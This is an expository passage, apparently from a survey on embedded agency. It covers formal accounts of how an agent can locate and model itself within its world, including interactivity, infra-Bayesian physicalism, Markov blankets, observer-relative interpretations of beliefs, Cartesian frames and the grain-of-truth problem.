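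Lewandowski and colleagues then ask the agent to maximise a quantity called interactivity. Let $b_t$ be its input and output at step $t$. With $K$ again for the length of the shortest program, its interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb I_T=K(b_{t:t+T-1})-K(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1})$$

The second term is the length of the shortest such program when it also has the past behaviour as input. Both terms are small for an agent that always does the same thing and large for one that follows coin tosses, so both agents have interactivity near zero. Interactivity is high only when behaviour is complex in itself but predictable from the past. The greatest possible interactivity of an agent with capacity $C$ lies, up to constants, between $\alpha C$ and $C$ for some $\alpha<1$. The lower bound comes from an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to search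 through the possible futures of a smaller agent.

The researchers propose that interactivity measures the capability for continually adaptive behaviour, and they call this a thesis because it is speculative. One reason to doubt it is the case of a robot that stores 1,000 random bits and recites them over and over. After one full recital, the next 1,000 bits have a complexity of about 1,000 on their own and close to zero given the past, so the robot's interactivity is about 1,000 bits, even though it only ever updates its place in the list.

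The version that Lewandowski and colleagues use in practice is harder to satisfy with a recital. An agent can't compute $K$ for its own behaviour, so they replace it with the errors of a predictor that forecasts what the agent will observe and do:

$$\hat{\mathbb I}_T\approx\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\Big[\delta_{t+k}^2(\theta_{t-1})-\delta_{t+k}^2(\theta_{t+k-1})\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a prediction error and $\theta$ now stands for the predictor's parameters. The first term comes from a copy of the predictor frozen at the present moment, and the second from a copy that continues to learn. If the predictor had already memorized the robot's list, learning couldn't reduce its errors any further, and reciting the list would yield zero interactivity. If the predictor stops learning, the two terms are equal and interactivity is also zero. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that stops learning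 is suboptimal under this objective, a result that is partly built into the definition.

In their experiments, the agent has no external environment and observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. At each step:

1. The policy, a neural network, generates a run of ten future actions.
2. The frozen and learning copies of a linear predictor forecast those actions, and the difference between their errors gives the estimated interactivity.
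3. The policy takes one training step towards higher interactivity, and the agent acts.
4. The real predictor learns from the action.

The policy networks had up to four layers. Those with only linear layers sustained their interactivity, and their actions formed a wave that kept changing. Networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. Widening the linear networks raised their interactivity slightly, while adding layers raised it much more but also made it oscillate more. Lewandowski and colleagues warn that training the four-layer networks works back through effectively $10\times4=40$ layers, and that the resulting instability could partly explain why the nonlinear networks failed.

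These agents were not simulated in a cellular world, so the experiments test the objective but not the account of embedding. The predictor is a self-model because it predicts only the agent's own actions, and the agent gains by acting in ways that this self-model could not have predicted at the start. But the agent has no beliefs about being embedded, so only the theorist knows that it is a pattern of cells.

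### Looking for one's own program

To have such a hypothesis, an agent needs a description of the whole world and some way to recognise itself in it. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes a method. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy mentions problems with Orseau and Ring's solution, which had little follow-up, and outlines this method. The agent knows its source code. It takes a hypothesis about the universe and searches for the places where that code is running. The agent should then expect to see the inputs that the code receives there.

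Kosoy and Appel want to do without bridging hypotheses, which they think distort an agent's beliefs. Suppose someone throws a towel over the robot's camera. To a separated agent, "all pixels are black" is a simple event, so the hypothesis that a constant of physics doubles whenever it happens is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. If the exception adds 20 bits, the hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing the robot saw before the towel counts against it. In physical terms, the same event is an intricate arrangement of particles in one particular camera, and an exception for it would add far more bits. A separated agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour the theory of evolution for explaining how such agents arose.

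Kosoy and Appel argue that the bits needed to specify a bridge can set back practical learners much more than a Solomonoff predictor, which makes up for a thousand bits after roughly a thousand bits' worth of mistakes. For example, if an agent is rewarded only for entering the right password of $n$ binary digits, the time it needs grows like $2^n$, which is about a million for 20 digits.

Their agent is not strictly Bayesian. Each of its hypotheses is an unweighted set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its worst expected loss over that set. This approach, infra-Bayesianism, is meant for agents whose hypothesis class leaves out the truth. Kosoy thinks this is true of every agent inside its world, because such an agent, like Emmy, is too small to hold a full description of that world.

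Kosoy's example is a sequence in which the even-numbered bits follow a rule and the odd-numbered bits are beyond the agent's understanding. A Bayesian agent has to assign some probabilities to the odd bits, and if these are wrong, it may never settle on the right rule for the even ones. A set of distributions can specify the rule for the even bits and include every possibility for the odd ones.

A physicalist hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of joint distributions over the physical state of the universe, $\varphi$, and a list $y$ of the outputs of every program in some finite collection. The agent doesn't know the true list because it can't run every program, and its own program is in the collection.

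The bridge transform adds a third item, $\alpha$, the set of output lists that the physical facts leave open. A program is running if every list in $\alpha$ gives the same output for it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) illustrates this with multiplication. If one list in $\alpha$ has 16 as the result of 7×9 and another has 42, nothing in the universe can depend on the result, so nobody has worked it out, entered it into a working calculator, or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

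A distribution over $(y,\alpha,\varphi)$ belongs to the bridge transform of $\Theta$, written $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$, if it meets two conditions:

1. The list $y$ is always in $\alpha$.
2. Take any function $s$ from output lists to output lists. Replace $y$ with $s(y)$, discard the cases in which $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$. The result must be in $\Theta$.

Discarding cases can leave a total probability below one, so the sets also contain incomplete distributions. The second condition means that changing the outputs that $\alpha$ leaves open must never produce a combination of outputs and physics that the hypothesis excludes.

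### Two rooms, two programs

Kosoy explains the approach with an agent that can be in a red room or a green room. Let $R$ be the program that computes what the agent does on seeing a red room, and $G$ the same for a green room. The room has a button, and each program outputs 1 if the agent presses it and 0 if not. The possible output lists are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the output of $R$ first.

Suppose the universe contains a single red room, whose lamp is on exactly when the agent presses the button, and the agent knows nothing about what its programs output. The hypothesis allows 00 and 01 with a dark lamp, and 10 and 11 with a lit one. When the lamp is lit, $\alpha$ can't contain 00 or 01, because switching to either would combine a lit lamp with an agent that didn't press the button. It can contain both 10 and 11, which have the same output for $R$ but different outputs for $G$, so $R$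 is running and $G$ need not be. This locates the agent in a red room, even though the hypothesis doesn't include the agent's point of view.

Other universes give other results. If both programs would press, so that $y$ is 11, the possibilities are these:

| The physical state depends on | Largest possible $\alpha$ | Programs certainly running |
|---|---|---|
| neither program | 00, 01, 10, 11 | none |
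| $R$ only | 10, 11 | $R$ |
| $G$ only | 01, 11 | $G$ |
| both programs | 11 | $R$ and $G$ |

To choose a policy, the agent finds each policy's worst expected loss among the cases in which its programs output what that policy prescribes. Let the loss be 0 if $R$ is running and outputs 1, and 1 otherwise. In the universe with the red room, the loss is 0 for pressing and 1 for not pressing, so the agent presses. Kosoy and Appel hold the agent responsible only for histories that it really experienced, meaning that the universe ran its program at every earlier point, and not for copies with false memories.

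A program can also be running with some probability. Suppose the lamp comes on with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1 and 0.2 if it outputs 0, and the agent is completely uncertain about the output. The two distributions over the lamp's state differ by 0.7 in total variation. Kosoy and Appel prove that the greatest probability the bridge transform allows for the program not running is one minus this difference, which is 0.3 here.

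The method fails if a hypothesis is a single distribution. Suppose the agent gives the outputs 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, and nothing physical depends on the program. If $\alpha$ contained both outputs, the function that replaces every output with 1 would give output 1 a probability of 1, but the hypothesis gives it 1/2. So $\alpha$ can contain only one output, and the program counts as running in a universe that never uses it. Kosoy says that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses more or less every program is always running. On her account, then, an agent with a single prior can't find itself this way. To do so, an agent has to leave the probabilities of its own program's outputs partly unspecified.

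Kosoy and Appel remove the channels from the description of the physical world but keep them as the inputs and outputs of the agent's own program. They still fix finite sets of actions and observations and a finite number of steps. This lets them recover the separated agent as a special case. An ordinary environment translates into a physicalist hypothesis under which each policy has the same expected loss as before, as long as the agent's computer doesn't simulate the agent itself.

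The bridge transform also gives a definite answer to Oesterheld's question of when a physical process implements an algorithm, though he might not accept it. The answer depends only on outputs, so if a hypothesis includes the fact that merge sort and insertion sort return the same list, a universe that reveals the output of one counts as running both. Kosoy and Appel question whether this is objective, since any fact about programs in a hypothesis automatically counts as physically realised. They tentatively reply that an agent that has learned a hypothesis is part of the universe, so the fact is now physically present in the agent, but they leave the matter open.

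### The monotonicity condition

The bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't. In the universe with the red room and a lit lamp, $\alpha$ could be the pair 10 and 11, but 10 alone also meets both conditions, and then $G$ is running too. Kosoy and Appel defend this by arguing that a closer look at the universe might always reveal some small feature that depends on $G$.

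This restricts what the agent can want. Suppose it dislikes green rooms and assigns a higher loss when $G$ is running. Because it judges by the worst case and can never exclude $G$, it would treat every universe as if $G$ were running. Its loss function might as well satisfy the monotonicity condition, that the loss never goes up when more programs run. With $L$ for the loss, and the outputs held fixed,

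$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(R)\ge L(R\text{ and }G),\qquad L(\text{neither})\ge L(G)\ge L(R\text{ and }G)$$

For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never be bad, even if that copy is in a torture chamber. For an agent that cares about the whole world, no outcome is worse than the destruction of everything. Kosoy and Appel call this "an odd state of affairs", because people can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing.

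They offer four responses, roughly in order of plausibility. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution gave them no reason to be. The formalism may be wrong. An agent may never be certain that death is final, and the chance of some afterlife would keep death from ranking as the worst case. Or perhaps one should accept the condition. They also suspect that the condition would seldom cause an AI to choose badly in practice, because an AI that has to choose between the end of everything and something worse is already in serious trouble. These responses don't remove the restriction, which Kosoy later called the strongest objection to the formalism.

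Ogren removes it with a new definition and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. His "conservative" bridge transform starts from the cases in which $\alpha$ is as large as possible, so that as few programs as possible are running. In the universe with the red room and a lit lamp, $\alpha$ is now the pair 10 and 11 and nothing smaller. The agent can therefore conclude that $G$ is not running, and it can prefer that.

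Narrowing a hypothesis should only rule possibilities out, as it did under the original transform, but under the conservative transform it can introduce new ones. Ogren's example has one program with two possible outputs and a universe with a single physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program isn't running. If it then learns that the output is 1, the only list left is the true one, and the program counts as running, although nothing physical has changed. Under the original transform, the agent would not have ruled out that the program was running before it learned the output.

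Kosoy and Appel had considered a repair of this kind in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn, but whether it does is unknown. Ogren regards the missing learning theory as the biggest remaining gap in physicalism. There is a theorem that a separated agent learns how well its own policy will do, but physicalism has no counterpart yet. Ogren adds that formal guarantees will need their own assumptions, such as that nothing corrupts the agent's memory.

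## The boundary as a feature of physics or of the description

Orseau and Ring place their agent on one tape of the world's machine, Lewandowski and colleagues assign it certain groups of cells, and Kosoy and Appel start from a given program. In each case, somebody has decided which part of the world is the agent before the theory begins. Physics may determine this boundary, in which case careful measurement would reveal it. Or the boundary may belong to a description, and someone with other purposes could draw it elsewhere. The answer matters for self-representation because it is hard to say whether a system models itself without knowing which part of the world the system is.

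### Finding a blanket in a network

The best-known attempt to derive the boundary from physics is neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which underlies active inference. It holds that we can treat any system that stays distinct from its surroundings as making approximately Bayesian inferences about them. The system's boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once given, make the inside statistically independent of the outside.

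Markov blankets come from Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks. In a network, the blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its co-parents, which are the other parents of its children. Take a robot on a floor that may be wet, with a technician who can force the motor signal on:

$$p(\text{floor})\,p(\text{technician})\,p(\text{sensor}\mid\text{floor})\,p(\text{memory}\mid\text{sensor})\,p(\text{signal}\mid\text{memory},\text{technician})\,p(\text{movement}\mid\text{signal},\text{floor})$$

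The memory's Markov blanket consists of its parent (the sensor), its child (the signal) and the signal's other parent (the technician). Once we know the values of those three variables, knowing the memory's value gives us no more information about the floor or the movement.

The technician is in the blanket because the technician and the memory can both turn on the signal. Suppose the memory holds a command to move half the time, the technician independently forces the signal on half the time, and either is enough to turn it on. If the signal is on, the probability that the memory held the command is 2/3. If we then learn that the technician did nothing, the probability rises to 1. The memory and the technician are independent, but they become dependent once we know the state of the signal. Statisticians call a common effect like this a collider, and a blanket that contains a collider has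 to contain its other causes too.

Friston divides the blanket into sensory states $s$ and active states $a$. With $m$ for the internal states and $e$ for the external ones, his condition is

$$p(m,e\mid s,a)=p(m\mid s,a)\,p(e\mid s,a)$$

An agent with a useful memory can easily fail this condition at a single moment. Suppose a floor is equally likely to be wet or dry and its state doesn't change. The agent's wheels slip half the time on a wet floor and a tenth of the time on a dry one. If the agent has only a current sensor reading of grip, the probability that the floor is wet is 36%. If its memory also contains two earlier slips, the probability is 93%. The memory therefore carries information about the floor that the current reading doesn't.

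One remedy is to condition on the blanket's whole history, as *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) does in stating the condition. This version always holds in the perception-action loop, because once every sensor value and action is given, each remaining factor in the product contains only memory states or only environment states. But the loop has this property because it assumes that the environment affects memory only through the sensor, so we had to know where the sensor was before we could write the loop down. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the intuition behind blankets to networks without cycles or time, whereas a robot's interaction with its surroundings is cyclic and happens over time.

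### From a blanket to beliefs

A blanket alone doesn't give the internal states any beliefs. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, sets out what the inferential reading requires:

1. The whole system has a steady state, meaning that the probabilities of its configurations don't change over time.
2. The independence condition holds for those probabilities.
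3. A smooth map relates the average internal state, given the blanket, to the average external state, given the blanket.

The last condition means we can interpret the robot's internal states as beliefs about the room. Suppose that when the robot's thermometer reads "warm", the room averages 25 degrees and a certain register in the robot averages 6. When it reads "cool", the averages are 15 degrees and 4. We can then work out the room's average temperature from the register's average, and on the inferential reading a register at 6 encodes a belief centred on 25 degrees. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) adds that the active states change the world so that sensations match predictions.

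Proponents differ over how the blanket relates to the physical boundary. According to *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), processes such as self-maintenance produce an organism's boundary, and the blanket is a formal description of that boundary. Friston makes the stronger claim that blankets arise wherever forces are short-range. If so, we should find blankets around simple things that resemble organisms.

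Pearson looked for Markov blankets in a simulation of two reacting chemicals that form spots. The spots consume one of the chemicals, grow, divide, compete and die. He compared the concentration in each spot's core with that in a ring just outside it, using about 96,000 observations of spots from one long run. He treated the net flow of the two chemicals across the spot's edge as the blanket.

If the flow were a blanket, knowing it would remove the dependence between core and ring. In a linear test, conditioning on the flow removed less than 40% of their shared variance. In a test that also detects nonlinear dependence, it increased the dependence from 0.075 to 0.130 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Pearson attributes this increase to the flow being a collider. The flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, so once it is fixed, a higher concentration inside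 tends to go with a higher one outside. When he conditioned on the concentrations at the edge instead, the dependence fell by only about a fifth.

A band of surrounding fluid about as thick as a spot's radius did separate the spot from everything beyond the band. Pearson points out that any short-range field would behave this way, and that this separation isn't evidence of inference. His test used averages and one natural choice of boundary, so it doesn't rule out a better blanket in the full state of the system. But if a thick enough band works around any patch of fluid, we can't use its existence to identify which patches are agents.

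### Blankets as tools and blankets as boundaries

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the term "Markov blanket" is used for two different things. A "Pearl blanket" is a property of a network used as a model, and it shows which variables a calculation can ignore. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues object that people defend claims about Friston blankets by appealing to the well-established mathematics of Pearl blankets.

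They also distinguish two research programmes. In inference with a model, a reasoner uses a network and its blankets as tools to work out hidden causes from data. The reasoner may be a scientist studying a brain or a brain studying the world. In inference within a model, the network contains the reasoner. Some of its variables are the agent, others are the environment, and the aim is to explain how the agent comes to infer the states of the environment.

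Every variable in a network has a blanket, so the second programme gives us a boundary only after we choose the internal variables. Friston's 2013 demonstration simulated a "primordial soup" of particles with short-range forces. He took the eight most densely coupled particles as the internal states and traced their parents, children and co-parents, which formed something like a membrane around them. Bruineberg and colleagues object that he chose the number of internal particles arbitrarily. He also counted only the electrochemical influences between particles, although the simulation included Newtonian forces.

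Co-parents create another difficulty. In a knee-jerk test, a doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's cortex can both activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If the cortical command is the internal state, the hammer is part of its blanket, as the technician is part of the robot's, though a hammer is an unlikely part of the patient's boundary. If we count the spinal neurons as internal instead, the hammer becomes one of their sensory states, and we seem to be saying that these neurons infer the doctor's intentions. The network also leaves out the tendon between the hammer and the neurons, and if we add it, the tendon replaces the hammer in the blanket.

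Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that Friston's followers must either keep the innocuous statistical notion, which implies little about where agents end, or add metaphysical premises, which then provide most of the support for any conclusion about where agents end. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but prefer a continuum between the two readings. *There is no “inference within a model”* is harsher, and argues that the second programme cannot be viably developed if we treat it as instrumental. In an earlier debate, Clark had already accepted in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the blankets of living things are neither unique nor stationary. He counts this in favour of his view that minds can extend beyond the skull.

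A measurement can test whether a proposed boundary screens off its interior, as Pearson's did, but somebody has to propose the boundary first.

### Agents that move

Sam Eisenstat's simpler objection, which Demski posted in 2023 as *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, is that a Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, while agents move around.

Suppose a robot on the third tile of a corridor will step to the second tile if a lamp is on and to the fourth if it is off. A physical model of the corridor has a variable for the contents of each tile at each time. A Markov blanket drawn around both the second and fourth tiles at the next step encloses the robot and an empty tile, while a blanket drawn around only one of them may miss the robot. Waiting to see where the robot goes doesn't help, because a blanket is defined by the model's probabilities before we learn the variables' values.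 We could add a variable for "the robot, wherever it is", but then we have already identified the agent and don't need a blanket to find it.

Demski's argument assumes that a blanket has to be a set of nodes in a causal network. John Wentworth pointed out in a comment that the definition works for any random variables, including complicated functions of the physical state. One such function is the temperature of the robot's casing, which has a value whichever way the robot goes. Demski agreed that the assumption was unnecessary and withdrew the argument.

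He also noted that, under the more general definition, we may no longer be able to say which of a blanket's variables are inputs and which are outputs if the blanket isn't built from a causal network. The post's main target was Andrew Critch's theory of boundaries in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, and Demski understood Critch to want exactly that distinction. Wentworth still thought that the simplest version of the blanket account was missing something about where the agent is. Demski replied that someone can know that skin temperature belongs to the blanket without knowing where the skin is. That is true, but to define the temperature of the casing for every arrangement of matter, we need some rule for recognising a casing. Eisenstat's argument therefore doesn't prove that agents have no blankets, but it is still difficult to find an agent in a purely physical model.

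### A self beyond the blanket

Even if a blanket marks off the robot, Friston's condition doesn't imply that the robot has a model of itself. The internal states encode beliefs about the external ones, but the condition doesn't require them to encode beliefs about each other.

Jakob Hohwy and John Michael, whom Bruineberg and colleagues quote, suggest how an agent might still come to model itself. An agent's actions affect what it senses, so when it infers the causes of its sensations, some of those causes lie within the agent. The part of its model that covers these causes is a model of the self, which then helps to shape further action. The action-unaware agents in the maze did something like this when they inferred which plan they had been following. However, an agent can do this only if its model covers more than external states.

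*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that an agent needs to represent its own boundary to learn the effects of its actions. A robot that presses a button and sees a lamp come on has to distinguish "my press lit the lamp" from "the lamp would have come on anyway". To do this, it has to treat the press as coming from outside the system it is studying, just as the separated agent treats its actions as having no parents in its model. On this argument, the boundary that matters is in the agent's own model, so the commentary places the Markov blanket "in the eye of the beholder". The agent would then represent its boundary but not its internal workings.

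### Beliefs assigned by an observer

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask when we may say that a physical system has beliefs, and they give the observer a formal role in the answer. They start with a machine that moves from state $m$ to state $u(m,s)$ when it receives input $s$, though they also allow random moves. The observer supplies a model $\kappa(h',s\mid h)$, the probability that a hidden state $h$ changes to $h'$ and produces the input $s$. The observer also supplies an interpretation map $\psi$, which assigns to each machine state $m$ a probability distribution $\psi(h\mid m)$ over the hidden states.

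The observer can't choose these freely. The beliefs have to change by Bayes' rule whenever the machine changes state:

$$\psi(h'\mid u(m,s))=\frac{\sum_h\psi(h\mid m)\,\kappa(h',s\mid h)}{\sum_{h,h''}\psi(h\mid m)\,\kappa(h'',s\mid h)}$$

This must hold for every state $m$ and every input $s$ that is possible under the beliefs at $m$. In other words, we get the same beliefs whether we interpret the machine's state and then apply Bayes' rule, or let the machine change and then interpret its new state.

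One of their examples is a machine that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of input. Let it watch a lamp, adding 1 to its counter $d$ for each "on" and subtracting 1 for each "off". The hidden state is a fixed fact about the lamp, which is on either three quarters or one quarter of the time. Let the map give the first possibility the probability $3^d/(1+3^d)$. When the counter stands at 1, this is 3/4. After another "on", Bayes' rule gives

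$$\frac{\frac34\cdot\frac34}{\frac34\cdot\frac34+\frac14\cdot\frac14}=\frac{9}{10}$$

The counter is now at 2, and the map also gives 9/10 for that value. The condition holds at every other value too, since each "on" triples the odds and each "off" divides them by three.

But the same counter has other consistent interpretations. If the observer's model says that the lamp is on either two thirds or one third of the time, the odds double instead of tripling:

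| Counter | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "on 3/4 of the time" rather than 1/4 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Probability of "on 2/3 of the time" rather than 1/3 | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |

No measurement of the counter can show which row contains its real beliefs. A turnstile that counts people in and out changes state in the same way, so both interpretations fit it too. Virgo and colleagues accept this and suggest that something outside the machine's dynamics, such as its designer's intention or its evolutionary history, might favour one interpretation.

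Physics still rules out some interpretations. Suppose the counter stops at 5. Another "on" then leaves it at 5, although Bayes' rule triples the odds. Only odds of zero or infinity stay the same when tripled, so the counter would have to be certain from the start and could never learn anything about the lamp's bias. This is a problem for an account of physical systems, because every real counter has a limit. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) say that their current definitions don't cover approximate inference. A theory of real robots would have to include it.

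Biehl and Virgo extend the account from beliefs to goals. They use partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are problems in which an agent acts for reward without seeing the full state of its environment. They count a system as an agent, relative to a POMDP, if its beliefs update consistently and its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs. The POMDP, including its rewards, is part of the interpretation. They begin with a machine that already has inputs and outputs, so they take the system's boundary for granted.

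The model also doesn't have to match the real environment. If the lamp is actually on half the time, the counter's beliefs are wrong but still consistent. In the original free energy literature, by contrast, the model comes from the actual dynamics of the external states, so the two can't differ. Virgo and colleagues see allowing this mismatch as an advantage, partly because it removes the need for a steady state.

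### What follows from successful control

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Their theorem proved less, and researchers have since built many simple machines that work with no apparent model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* recovers a version of the claim using interpretation maps, with sets of possibilities instead of probabilities.

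The observer chooses a good set $G$, which contains the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ inside $G$ that the combined system never leaves once it is in it. We can then read the beliefs off $R$. When the agent is in state $x$, it believes that the environment is in one of the states $y$ for which the pair $(x,y)$ is in $R$:

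$$\psi(x)=\{\,y:(x,y)\in R\,\}$$

Consider a room whose temperature can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. A heater raises the temperature by one when it is on, and the temperature falls by one when the heater is off. After each change, the thermostat turns the heater on if the temperature is 1 or 2 and off if it is 3 or 4. Success means staying at 2 or 3. If the heater is on at temperature 2, the room goes to 3 and the heater turns off; the room then returns to 2 and the heater turns on again. So $R$ contains the pairs (on, 2) and (off, 3). We can therefore interpret the thermostat as believing that the temperature is 2 when the heater is on and 3 when it is off, and these beliefs update correctly.

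The theorem holds for every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, and the paper treats this as a trivial model. A detective who rules out suspects one by one is at the other extreme. Without any change to the machine, our thermostat would become as trivial as the doorstop if the observer counted all four temperatures as success and let $R$ contain every combination. Both heater states would then get the belief that the temperature is somewhere between 1 and 4.

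The theorem also covers systems that regulate themselves. For a robot that keeps its own battery charged, the good set concerns the robot's state, but $\psi$ still returns a set of environment states. On this account, the robot therefore has beliefs about sockets and floors, and a system can regulate itself without having a model of itself.

A related result does put the controller inside what it models. The internal model principle, from control theory, holds that a controller can cancel a class of disturbances only if it contains a model of their source. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) separates the environment that produces the disturbances, the plant that the controller acts on, and the controller. It assumes that the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there, and that the controller then no longer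 needs input from the plant. A controller that has to keep correcting for noise violates the second assumption.

Suppose a robot holds a tray level on a ship that rolls in a regular four-step cycle. Once the robot's controller has settled, it runs through four states in time with the ship. The state of the whole system determines the controller's state, and the controller's cycle is a simplified copy of the whole system's. Baltieri and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the settled controller always models the whole system in this sense, and the whole system includes the controller.

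They get the traditional result, in which the controller models the environment alone, only by also assuming that each state of the settled environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole. They find this assumption hard to motivate. It fails, for example, if the controller also keeps track of whether the current roll is odd or even. The controller then has eight states and the ship has four, so the ship's state no longer determines the controller's.

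They also prove that a model of this kind always yields an interpretation map, which assigns to each controller state the set of full-system states in which it occurs. The self-representation in this map is trivial, because a controller in its second state merely "believes" that the controller is in its second state. In fact, any machine with a deterministic update rule has a consistent interpretation of this sort. The hidden state is the machine's own state, which changes by the machine's own rule, and the map always assigns certainty to the correct state. Under this interpretation, even the turnstile has perfect knowledge of itself. If an observer may choose the interpretation, some form of self-representation requires almost nothing of the machine, so a useful account has to demand more than consistency.

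### Many ways to divide one world

The good regulator paper suggests that one might remove the observer by studying every possible division of a system into agent and environment. Demski's co-author Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, a formalism that allows many divisions of one world without treating any as the true one.

A Cartesian frame is a matrix. Its rows are the ways the agent could be, its columns are the ways the environment could be, and each entry is the world that results. Formally, it is a function $A\times E\to W$ from agent options and environment options to possible worlds. Suppose a robot in a dark or light room can press a button, and its choice may depend on the light:

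| Robot | Dark room | Light room |
|---|---|---|
| Always press | pressed, dark | pressed, light |
| Never press | idle, dark | idle, light |
| Press only if light | idle, dark | pressed, light |
| Press only if dark | pressed, dark | idle, light |

The frame derives what the robot can control and observe from the matrix, whereas the loop starts with fixed sensor and action variables. The robot controls whether the button is pressed, because one row guarantees a press and another prevents it. It observes whether the room is light or dark, because for any two rows there is a third that matches the first in light rooms and the second in dark rooms.

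The robot can't observe its own press in this sense. It would need a row that matches "never press" if the button is pressed and "always press" if it isn't, which is contradictory. The same argument applies to every frame with at least one column, so no agent in such a frame both controls and observes the same event. The robot can still remember a press afterwards, but its present choice can't depend on what that choice turns out to be.

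Now suppose that the robot has one module for dark rooms and another for light rooms. We can count the dark-room module as part of the environment, without changing anything in the world:

| Light-room module | Dark, other module presses | Dark, other module idles | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | pressed, dark | idle, dark | pressed, light |
| Idle | pressed, dark | idle, dark | idle, light |

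The four possible worlds are the same as before, but the agent no longer controls whether the button is pressed, since the other module decides in the dark. Both matrices are correct, because one describes what the robot can do and the other describes what one of its modules can do.

A frame doesn't show how to find an agent among particles, and it contains no probabilities or learning. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski lists Cartesian frames among the frameworks that he didn't think could define an agent's boundary, though he saw no reason in principle why a suitable definition couldn't exist. (This was before he changed his mind about blankets.)

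The boundary between agent and environment can move, which is useful for self-representation. In the second matrix, the agent may be uncertain about the dark-room module, so an agent that learns about its environment could learn about this part of the robot too. We could instead move the light-room module across the boundary, so that the agent could learn about that one. If we moved both, the matrix would have a single row, and the agent would have nothing to choose.

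## Can the agent's own behaviour be among its hypotheses?

Catt and colleagues simply assumed that Self-AIXI has a grain of truth about itself, meaning that its prior includes its own policy. This is usually false even when the prior covers every policy that a program could carry out, because a Bayesian planner using such a prior is harder to compute than any policy in it.

### Why the planner is missing from its own list

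The reason is a diagonal argument, which defeats a predictor by building something that does the opposite of what the predictor expects. Suppose an agent gives positive prior probability to every lamp that a program could run, and some program computes the agent's predictions exactly. Someone could then build a contrary lamp, whose program computes the agent's probability for "on" before each reading. The program switches the lamp off if that probability is 1/2 or more, and on otherwise.

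A program runs this lamp, so the lamp is on the agent's list. But the agent never gives the actual reading a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit on every reading. If the lamp has a prior probability of 1/1024, the bounded-loss guarantee limits the total loss to ten bits. This contradiction shows that no program computes the agent's predictions, so an agent that can learn every computable lamp isn't computable itself.

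AIXI has the same problem one level up. Its hypotheses are the lower semicomputable environments, but AIXI itself isn't lower semicomputable. Meulemans and colleagues point out that embedded Bayesian agents have this problem too. If such an agent's hypotheses are the lower semicomputable universes, they don't include any universe that contains the agent.

We could try to give the hypotheses more computing power with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why no oracle with fixed answers is enough. The best predictor for programs that use an oracle $A$ can't be computed with $A$. It can be computed with a stronger oracle $A'$, but if the hypotheses can use $A'$ too, the best predictor for them can't be computed with $A'$. The same problem recurs with each stronger oracle, so the planner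 always needs more computing power than its hypotheses have.

Small lists of simple policies can have the same trouble, but some avoid it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example with two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy on the list cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these policies its opponent follows, its best reply is also on the list, so the list has a grain of truth.

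Suppose the list also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player has defected once, and the opponent has responded by defecting. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, the player can restore cooperation by cooperating again, losing a point or two in the process. With a hundred rounds to go, this is worth trying even if there is only a 10% chance that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat. But none of the original policies cooperates after a defection, and tit-for-tat never cooperates right after the opponent has defected, so the best reply is missing from the list. If we add it, each player has one more policy to prepare for, and the best reply may change to one that is also missing.

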